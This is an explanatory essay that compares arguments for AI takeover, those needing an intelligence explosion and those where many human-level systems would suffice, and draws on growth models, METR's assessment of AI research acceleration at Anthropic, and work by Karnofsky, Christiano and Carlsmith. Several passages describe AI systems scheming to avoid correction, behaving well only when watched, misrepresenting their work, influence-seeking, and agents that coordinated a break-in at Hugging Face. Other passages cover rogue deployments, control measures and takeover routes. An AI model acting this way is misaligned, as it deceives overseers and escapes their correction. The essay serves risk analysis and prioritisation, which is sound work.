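# What to prioritise if AI takeover depends on an intelligence explosion, and what if it does not

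## Two kinds of argument for AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting power over what happens on Earth, against people's wishes and in a way people can't reverse. Paul Christiano co-invented one of the training methods behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he sees a high risk of a takeover within three years. Many researchers doubt this, and those who take the danger seriously disagree about what to do first.

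A foundation with a fixed budget, a government with room for one AI bill or a laboratory with a small security team may have to choose between trying to slow the research that AI systems now do on AI and trying to secure the systems that already exist. The choice depends partly on which argument for AI takeover one accepts. Some arguments work only if AI very quickly comes to far exceed human ability, while others would work with large numbers of systems about as capable as skilled people.

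### The terms

In a takeover, AI systems gain power over people, whether or not anyone dies. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compare a person trying to stop such systems to a person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he counts the end of human self-determination as a disaster even if nobody does. If people contain an AI cyberattack, it is not a takeover, even if the damage is ruinous.

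Roughly human-level AI is about as able as skilled people at most work done on a computer, though people can copy it and it may run faster. A system that could do the whole job of a remote software engineer, and that of a remote accountant, would qualify. The term is loose, and a reader commenting on the essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that ability varies enormously even within the top 1% of people, and that software takes in data much faster than eyes and ears do. Superintelligence means AI much more able than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, such as a system that outdoes leading specialists in biology, hacking and diplomacy. A chess engine does not qualify because it excels at only one task. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a slightly higher bar in Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, requiring AI to be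 better than the best human at every mental task.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, test and train better AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured the share of its research and development done by AI systems with only high-level human supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The phrase goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that after the first smarter-than-human machine "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*). CSET notes that some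 observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in how laboratories use AI today, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Scheming is a narrower kind of misalignment in which the system hides its misaligned goals on purpose, to gain power or avoid correction. A schemer might behave well whenever it expects its developers to be watching, because it expects them to retrain it if they learn its goals. A model that openly cheats on a coding test is misaligned but is not scheming.

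AI control means safeguards meant to prevent catastrophe even if the AI system is scheming. For example, a company might restrict what a coding agent can access and have someone else review its actions. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* traces the name to a research agenda from Redwood, an AI safety organisation, and contrasts control with alignment, which tries to keep AI systems from acquiring conflicting goals. Much control work aims to prevent a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside or outside a company without its knowledge or permission. For instance, an agent might copy itself to a rented server and keep working there. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities improve, especially through automated AI research. One example is the speed limit on capabilities growth in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence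 Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

### Deleting the explosion

A simple test sorts most arguments for takeover. Delete the premise that automated AI research rapidly lifts AI far above human level, leave everything else in place, and see whether the conclusion still follows. Here is a short argument to try it on:

1. Automated AI research will carry AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within months, before anyone knows how to align it.
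2. People cannot oversee or stop misaligned systems that far above them, so those systems will take over.

Without line 1, line 2 has nothing to apply to. There may still be misaligned systems, but nothing in the argument gives them an overwhelming advantage. This is a fast-climb argument: it fails if no intelligence explosion carries AI far beyond human level. Now a different one:

1. Companies will run enormous numbers of roughly human-level AI systems, with access to money, computers and machinery across the economy.
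2. If enough of those systems are misaligned and act together, they can outnumber and outspend the people who try to stop them.

No line of this argument mentions an intelligence explosion, so the deletion removes nothing. This is a human-level argument, meaning its conclusion still follows if AI systems never become much more able than skilled people. The test shows only what an argument depends on, so it doesn't establish whether line 2 is true.

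The same person can make both kinds of argument. Christiano's warning about the coming year is mostly a fast-climb argument. In an interview quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he names the automation of AI development as his main short-term worry, because it could rapidly raise both the quality and the quantity of research labour. Yet he also says in his lectures that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. That comparison is worrying even without an intelligence explosion, though less clearly so if agents of that ability could not have won.

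How much this distinction matters depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is, and informed people disagree about that. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while fellow researcher Ege Erdil gave around 20%, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will accelerate in a sustained way from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, based on data he describes as low-confidence, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those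 at frontier companies. That gap could reflect inside knowledge at the companies or the kind of people who choose to work there.

The test combines how fast AI improves with how capable it becomes. An argument that requires superintelligence, but holds whether it takes six months or thirty years to arrive, belongs to neither kind.

### What "capability-agnostic" leaves in

The human-level argument does not depend on how far AI eventually surpasses people, but it does require some minimum level of capability. A chatbot that answers one question at a time and then stops cannot take over anything, however many people use it.

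The essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* examines the lower limit by listing the reasons no human has taken over the world and checking which would also stop a single human-level AI. Several would. People can defeat a single AI by deleting its files, which is easier than killing a person. It could start an online business, but it would probably earn no more than average, because systems of similar ability would be competing for the same opportunities. If it killed everyone, it would have to keep the power on and repair broken hard drives by itself. Much of this changes if the AI can copy itself. Copies survive the deletion of the original and can specialise, and an AI that can copy itself can also test changes to its own workings more safely than a person can.

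A commenter on the essay illustrates the point about numbers with a calculation. If a thousand separate obstacles each have a 1% chance of stopping an AI from achieving world domination, its chance of getting past all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. If a thousand such AIs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 4%, but with a hundred thousand it is about 99%. The figures are made up, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because people would react to the first failures and copies of one model would tend to fail in the same places. Copies that cooperated, though, might do much better than copies acting alone.

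The human-level argument depends on systems that can plan over long periods, work without a person checking each step, and act in large numbers towards compatible goals. Today's systems meet these conditions unevenly. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But these systems still disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can finish.

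Having enough AIs looks like the easier condition to meet. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI model produces about 500,000 when it does a research task that would take a person a working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as current ones. The estimate is relevant to both kinds of argument, because the AIs could do AI research and produce their own successors (the fast-climb argument) or be numerous enough to pose a threat without doing so (the human-level argument).

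### From an argument to a priority

Even someone who completely accepts one of these arguments needs four more premises to conclude that they should fund or legislate for anything in particular. They need to know when the danger arises, how much time there is to act, which intervention affects the danger, and what that intervention would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

The timing of a possible takeover includes the stage of AI development as well as the date. Christiano expects that people would lose the ability to control AI systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, so safety tests that the law requires only before public release could come after control had been lost. If trouble is expected only once AI agents run much of the economy, the same tests would come early enough to matter.

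Separately, priorities depend on how much time there is to act, because some measures take years. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A five-year project to develop ways of verifying an international treaty makes sense on Erdil's date, but it would finish too late to help if Kokotajlo is right. Given this uncertainty, Chan and colleagues conclude that legal and institutional safeguards must be in place before an explosion begins, because it may be too late to act afterwards.

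On Christiano's view, a fast-climb argument supports work on security almost as directly as it supports slowing down. He accepts such an argument and thinks laboratories should pause further algorithmic progress. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he wants the pause to last until the laboratories can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the explosion, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Thezvi agrees that theft could matter a great deal but thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause. If so, a pause without perfect security looks better than Christiano suggests.

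People who agree on everything else tend to disagree about the downsides of slowing AI development and the chance of succeeding. In a joint statement reprinted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, leaders of AI companies ask for the option to buy time but describe every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. He told Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly heads of laboratories and national leaders, could be enough. Among the downsides, Chan and colleagues mention delayed medical cures and the possibility that a government might use its powers to slow every company except a favoured one. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said in his second lecture that going without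 AI systems while others use them also carries risks.

An example with invented numbers shows how these premises can change which work a funder should prioritise. Suppose a funder puts the risk of takeover by way of an explosion at 30% and the risk of takeover by human-level systems at 10%. She is considering two grants of equal cost, one for pacing and one for control. For pacing, she puts the chance that there is enough time at 50%, the share of the explosion risk that a successful effort would remove at 80%, and the chance of success at 10%. Multiplying these by the 30% gives an expected reduction in takeover risk of 1.2 percentage points. For control, the corresponding figures are 90%, 40% and 60%, and multiplying them by the 10% gives about 2.2 points. She should therefore fund control, even though she thinks the fast-climb argument is more likely to be right. If Irving then persuades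 her that pacing has a 30% chance of success, its value rises to 3.6 points and she should fund pacing instead, although her view of the two arguments hasn't changed.

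## The argument that depends on an intelligence explosion

The funder's 30% for takeover by way of an explosion is an estimate about five claims taken together:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI systems do better research, and this feedback outruns both the growing difficulty of the research and the limits on computing power.
3. The feedback lasts long enough to produce superintelligence.
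4. Superintelligence arrives before people can align it or oversee it.
5. The superintelligence is misaligned, and it wins.

If any of these claims is false, this argument fails, although a different one may still succeed. The evidence is better for the claims near the top of the list, and since November 2026 much of it has come from one investigation at one company.

### From Good to *AI 2027*

Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument gives no reason to expect this process to take months rather than decades.

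In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort and skill available, and growth speeds up unless the system becomes harder to improve just as fast. Bostrom also defended the argument's later steps, that a project far enough ahead could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that a misaligned system might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong.

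In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors turned the argument into a dated scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a fictional American company uses each generation of its AI to build the next. In the darker of the two endings, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people have lost any real chance of controlling their future, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) Hundreds of thousands of copies of a model do the research in *AI 2027*, which is closer to how AI companies now work than the single brilliant machine Good had imagined.

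### When the loop speeds up and when it runs down

A growth model borrowed from economics makes Bostrom's fraction precise. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let L stand for the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises in a year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, but researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

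While people do the research, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does the research, L grows with A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or better ones. If L is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger, even though AI does all the work.

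Two invented cases show how much a small difference in λ − β changes the pace of growth. In both, the first doubling takes six months. If λ − β is 0.25, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the last, so the fifth takes three months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about two years and seven months, and even an endless series of doublings would take only 6.3 times as long as the first, or a little over three years. If λ − β is −0.25, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, so the fifth takes a year and the same thousandfold gain takes more than twelve years.

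Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must break down at some point. The number of doublings before then is what matters for takeover. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. Those predictions depend on assumptions about exponents like these two.

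The writer Ramez Naam made an early case in 2014 that the loop would not sustain itself. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, which is less intelligent than the machine itself. The weakness in this argument is that AI researchers start from the last model and keep what already works, so a machine can add to its own design without having to recreate it. Naam's underlying worry, that smarter minds are much harder to design, still applies, and the growth model represents it as a large β.

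### Scarce experiments

The model so far leaves out chips, which researchers need as well as time and ideas. They need chips because finding out whether a new training method works requires training an AI model with it.

A research project might take ten days, five of thinking and coding and five of waiting for experiments to run. AI that makes the thinking and coding ten times faster shortens the project to five and a half days. AI that makes them instantaneous shortens it to five, so the project can never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes.

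That example assumes that labour can't make up for missing compute at all. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), uses a simple formula with a milder assumption, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally and each can partly replace the other. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace, with no ceiling. Clever researchers can make up for some of the missing compute by getting more out of each experiment, for example by choosing better experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

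Even her milder assumption can turn an explosion into a slowdown. In the accelerating case above, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. If experiment compute stays fixed, the square root halves labour's exponent to 0.375, so λ − β becomes −0.125 and each doubling takes 9% longer than the last. If the company instead increases its chips by a fixed percentage each year, progress in this version settles into exponential growth at a rate set by how fast it adds chips.

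Better software can ease the shortage, though. If it halves the compute that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If the compute needed per experiment keeps falling as fast as A rises, the exponent returns to 0.75 and an explosion follows again. So the disagreement is partly about whether researchers can test ideas on small models or need to test them at full scale. Companies can also buy more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue pays for compute. On his figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But building a data centre can take much longer than earning the money for it, which matters if the explosion lasts only months.

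### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence for choosing between these versions of the model. Their closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute, staff numbers and the scores of unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

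The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

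Both figures concern well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a right answer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warnings that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

The result also depends on which models are counted. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but by allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. Mythos came from a much bigger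 training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring such a jump. Once Ord accounts for it, the remaining trend is less steep. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, but thinks three newer internal models rule that out. Those three finished training between July and October, so the case against a one-off jump rests on a few months of data. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and told readers he came away convinced.

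### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster AI progress supports the fast-climb argument only if AI is causing it, because otherwise there is no feedback loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

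The public evidence for the 80% is thin. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with the figure but proves little. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

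METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable if the speed-up is dangerous. But readers still have to take METR's word that the speed-up is due to AI and that there are no bottlenecks, the two findings that bear most directly on the loop.

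Anthropic's own estimates were lower. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and thought "roughly two" would have told the public more. According to thezvi, Anthropic still had not found a sustained twofold speed-up due to AI in September, when the technical report for its Opus 5.5 model put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

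METR and Anthropic disagree less than the headlines suggest. If total progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone gives a speed-up of about 1.7. That is consistent with Anthropic's September position, and METR's confidence interval also extends well below two. METR also included models that were not finished when Anthropic wrote its August report. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, however, does not require AI alone to double the pace. As Cotra reads it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says so too in its latest stock-market filing, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

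None of this amounts to AI doing AI research by itself. The researchers METR interviewed said that AI speeds up the work mainly as an assistant, though they also described early signs of autonomous contributions. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

The argument may not require full automation, however. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI did all of it. METR's November findings support that objection, because a company whose people still direct the research is already moving about twice as fast.

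### From a doubling to an explosion

An intelligence explosion would require the pace of progress to keep increasing, not just double once. Rodriguez gives the example of two years of progress happening in one year, then in six months, then in three, then in six weeks. METR's measurement covers the first of these steps. A single year of data can't show whether the pace will keep rising or settle at its new level.

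Cotra's argument that it will keep rising starts from how much help researchers must already be getting. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods, so if compute growth hasn't accelerated, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. By the square-root rule, that takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps growing. She estimates about 10 times today, with wide uncertainty. She means that every researcher works as if they had ten days for every actual day, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved as much.

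If she is right, even a flat twofold pace means that AI's contribution is growing. That would conflict with earlier scepticism. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was enabling Anthropic's staff to do four hours' work in every hour.

But by the same arithmetic, larger speedups require far more labour. If methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast, as at the upper end of Cotra's range, then a fourfold pace requires methods to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes roughly 30 to 50 times the original labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers at one company doesn't settle whether that much labour is available, because Cotra's figure measures how much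 faster each researcher gets everything done, and millions of extra assistants may mostly wait for one another and for chips.

Evidence about bottlenecks would help most here. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that was likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its picture changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed the supporting analysis from the public version. The finding counts against the claim that scarce experiments have already capped progress. It is much weaker evidence about a research programme moving ten times as fast, which would strain the supply of chips in ways nobody has yet observed.

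Some well-informed people have changed their forecasts substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Rodriguez, he now considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely because of the report. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. These forecasts assume that the measured doubling will lead to further acceleration. That is plausible, but it requires λ to exceed β by enough, and for long enough, with the compute that companies will actually have.

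### From faster research to superintelligence

A rapid feedback loop could still stop short of superintelligence. METR relied on tests that a computer can grade, and much of the training that produced the models also rewarded answers of this kind. A computer can grade little of the work of running a company or judging a rival's intentions. AI might therefore become extremely good at mathematics and programming while remaining unexceptional at the skills it would need to outmanoeuvre governments.

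The tests can also miss progress. Rodriguez cites METR as observing that scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even as AI has begun to solve famous problems that had been open for decades. AI that is superhuman only at AI research might also work out how to train AI for everything else. That possibility makes research ability more important than the current gaps, but it assumes that better training methods can teach the missing skills without years of practice in the world.

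### Whether safety can keep up

If AI progress doubles in speed, people have half as long to study each level of capability before the next arrives. Some safety work can't easily be sped up. An investigator has to interview staff and wait for data, and a company may want to watch how a model behaves over months of ordinary use. Even at today's pace, Anthropic finished training at least one new model while METR's staff were still working on their assessment. If progress were ten times faster, an assessment of that length would span about two years of progress at today's pace.

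AI could accelerate safety research too. If it accelerated safety and capabilities research equally, developers could still do as much safety work before each advance in capabilities, however quickly the advances came. Safety research is harder to evaluate, however. A developer can check whether a new training method raises a test score, but a scheming model and an honest one may give the same answers on every test. The speed-up METR measured was on well-specified tasks, which tell us least about progress in alignment. People also have to decide whether to trust safety research done by a system whose motives are in question. These difficulties don't prove that safety research must fall behind, and laboratories could choose to put far more of their AI labour into it.

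### Whether the superintelligence would be misaligned and would win

Bostrom expects conflict because, he argues, an AI system could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A system with even slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar conclusion without relying on a rapid rise in AI capabilities.

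The evidence from current systems is suggestive at best. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, but a model can break rules to finish a task without having lasting aims of its own. An explosion makes the problem worse in one respect, because each generation of AI helps train the next. A flaw in one model could pass to all its successors before anyone catches it.

Taking over would require more than intelligence. A superintelligence would need electricity, chips and eventually a way to keep them running without people, and factories take time to build. AI systems from rival companies might also help people resist. But a superintelligence could hire people, persuade them, or find weaknesses in software faster than anyone could repair them, and it might hide its intentions until it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Shlegeris thinks AIs would probably take over if companies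 built superintelligence within the next year. No experiment has tested that judgement, and it is hard to see how one could do so safely.

### Which intervention breaks which claim

An intervention can defeat the argument by making just one of its claims false.

| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| AI comes to do most AI research | Limits on how much AI research companies hand over to AI |
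| The feedback outruns harder ideas and scarce compute | Caps on the chips available for experiments; pacing |
| The feedback produces superintelligence | A halt at an agreed level of capability |
| Superintelligence arrives before people can align or oversee it | Faster safety research; pacing that gives people longer to test each model |
| The superintelligence is misaligned | Alignment that works and survives from one model to the next |
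| The misaligned superintelligence wins | Containment and stronger defences, if they can hold against something so capable |

AI control has little weight in the last row because few people expect it to work on a superintelligence for long. It is more useful earlier, while the systems doing the research are still roughly human-level, because it could stop a scheming model from sabotaging safety work or secretly shaping its successor.

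Better security would keep a thief from using a company's models to restart the intelligence explosion elsewhere after that company had stopped. Anthropic says it has now crossed the threshold by which its policy calls for its models to be harder to steal and for closer monitoring of everything inside its AI development. Rodriguez reports that the company has so far said only that it is evaluating the implications.

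## The argument that human-level AI would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people could lose to AI even if the feedback loop ends early and AI never becomes much more able than skilled people, because there could be so many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he asks readers to imagine that another planet has a fast-growing population of highly skilled people, comparable in size to our own, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if this would be alarming, a similar number of AI systems should be too.

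His argument has five steps:

1. Training a human-level AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it.
2. The company that trains it can therefore run an enormous number of copies straight away.
3. The copies earn money and do research, which leads to more copies, until they rival humanity in numbers and resources.
4. The copies work together against people.
5. A population of that size and skill would win.

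Karnofsky gives reasons for every step except the fourth, which he assumes in order to ask what would follow. His post therefore shows at most that people would be in serious trouble if misaligned systems chose to cooperate, not that a takeover is likely.

### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky takes his inputs from "biological anchors", a report in which Cotra used comparisons with the brain to forecast when AI might match people. He counts computing power in single arithmetic operations and imagines the first human-level system arriving around 2036:

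- Training the system takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16, so the computing power that went into training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year.

The copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

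The estimated number of copies is a ratio, so a tenfold error in either input changes it tenfold. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure he would get 30 million copies. The estimate of training compute probably matters more, because it could be wrong by a larger factor. Karnofsky's figure is near the 30th percentile on one of Cotra's methods, so on that method the true requirement was more likely to be higher than lower. The more computing power people need to train human-level AI, the more copies they can run on the day they succeed. If someone trained the system with a thousandth of the computing power, and each copy took as much to run as before, the number of copies would fall from 300 million to 300,000.

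Experience with language models suggests that the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it is smaller than Karnofsky assumed. As a rule of thumb, the computing power that trains a language model could generate roughly as much text as the model learned from. If a human-level model learned from 100 trillion tokens, and a working day takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the computing power that trained it would provide 200 million days of work, or about 800,000 workers for a year. But companies are no longer limited to the computing power of a single training run. On Chan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI could generate 100 trillion tokens in ten days, which is how they get 20 million researchers at one company. The number of copies now depends mostly on how many chips companies have for running AI.

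Neither 20 million nor 300 million workers would rival humanity. To reach 5 billion, 300 million copies would have to multiply about 17-fold, and 20 million would have to multiply 250-fold. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn enough to rent more hardware, since each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. But the third step could take a long time, because the millionth AI trader would earn much less than the first and factories can make only a limited number of chips each year.

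However, AI systems might not need to match humanity's numbers to take over. Small armies have conquered much larger populations, and what the copies of an AI system control matters at least as much as how many there are. A hundred thousand copies running a country's power grid and payment systems would be more dangerous than a billion answering customers' emails.

Karnofsky's argument does contain a feedback loop. He suggests that the copies could research ways to run more AI on the same chips, which could lead to explosive growth in their numbers. This would raise software efficiency (A in the growth model), but the gain would be used to run more copies instead of making each one more capable. If the deletion test removes this loop too, the copies can still multiply by buying hardware, only more slowly, so his argument passes the test and counts as a human-level argument.

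### Christiano's breakdown and Carlsmith's premises

Three years before Karnofsky, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a loss of control that doesn't require AI systems to agree on a plan. It opens by rejecting the stereotype of one powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers. In the slow part of his account, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might discourage reports because that works as well as preventing crimes. If many institutions make the same mistake, society drifts away from what people want and gradually loses the ability to correct itself.

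The sudden part of Christiano's account begins with training that favours influence-seeking systems. Such a system may do better in training than others because performing well while its developers are judging it helps it gain influence. These systems come to run much of the economy. Then a war or a large cyberattack creates conditions that were absent from their training, and some of them go wrong, along with others that depend on them. People can't restore order because too much of what they rely on is failing at once. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

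Neither part needs an intelligence explosion or AI much cleverer than skilled people. The slow part isn't quite an AI takeover, since people can lose power without any AI system gaining it. The sudden part is a takeover if the influence-seeking systems end up in charge. The sudden part also weakens the assumption in Karnofsky's fourth step, because systems that fail at the same moment can do much of the damage that conspiring systems could. However, it requires people to depend on AI across the economy, and reaching that point could take much longer than training a capable model.

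Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explains how people might become so dependent. AI systems think quickly, exist in large numbers and have seen far more data about their own field than any person has. Today, someone who applies AI to a field often has to understand that field well, but AI could take over the work of applying it too. People could then lose track of how the economy works even if no single system were a genius.

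The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith addresses something Karnofsky sets aside, which is why AI systems would turn against people at all. His premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concern the period up to 2070 and run roughly as follows:

1. Developers will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, with a good understanding of their situation.
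2. Developers will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great harm.
5. Their power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

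Carlsmith put a probability on each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) supports the fourth premise with much the same argument as Bostrom's, that power helps a system achieve its goals.

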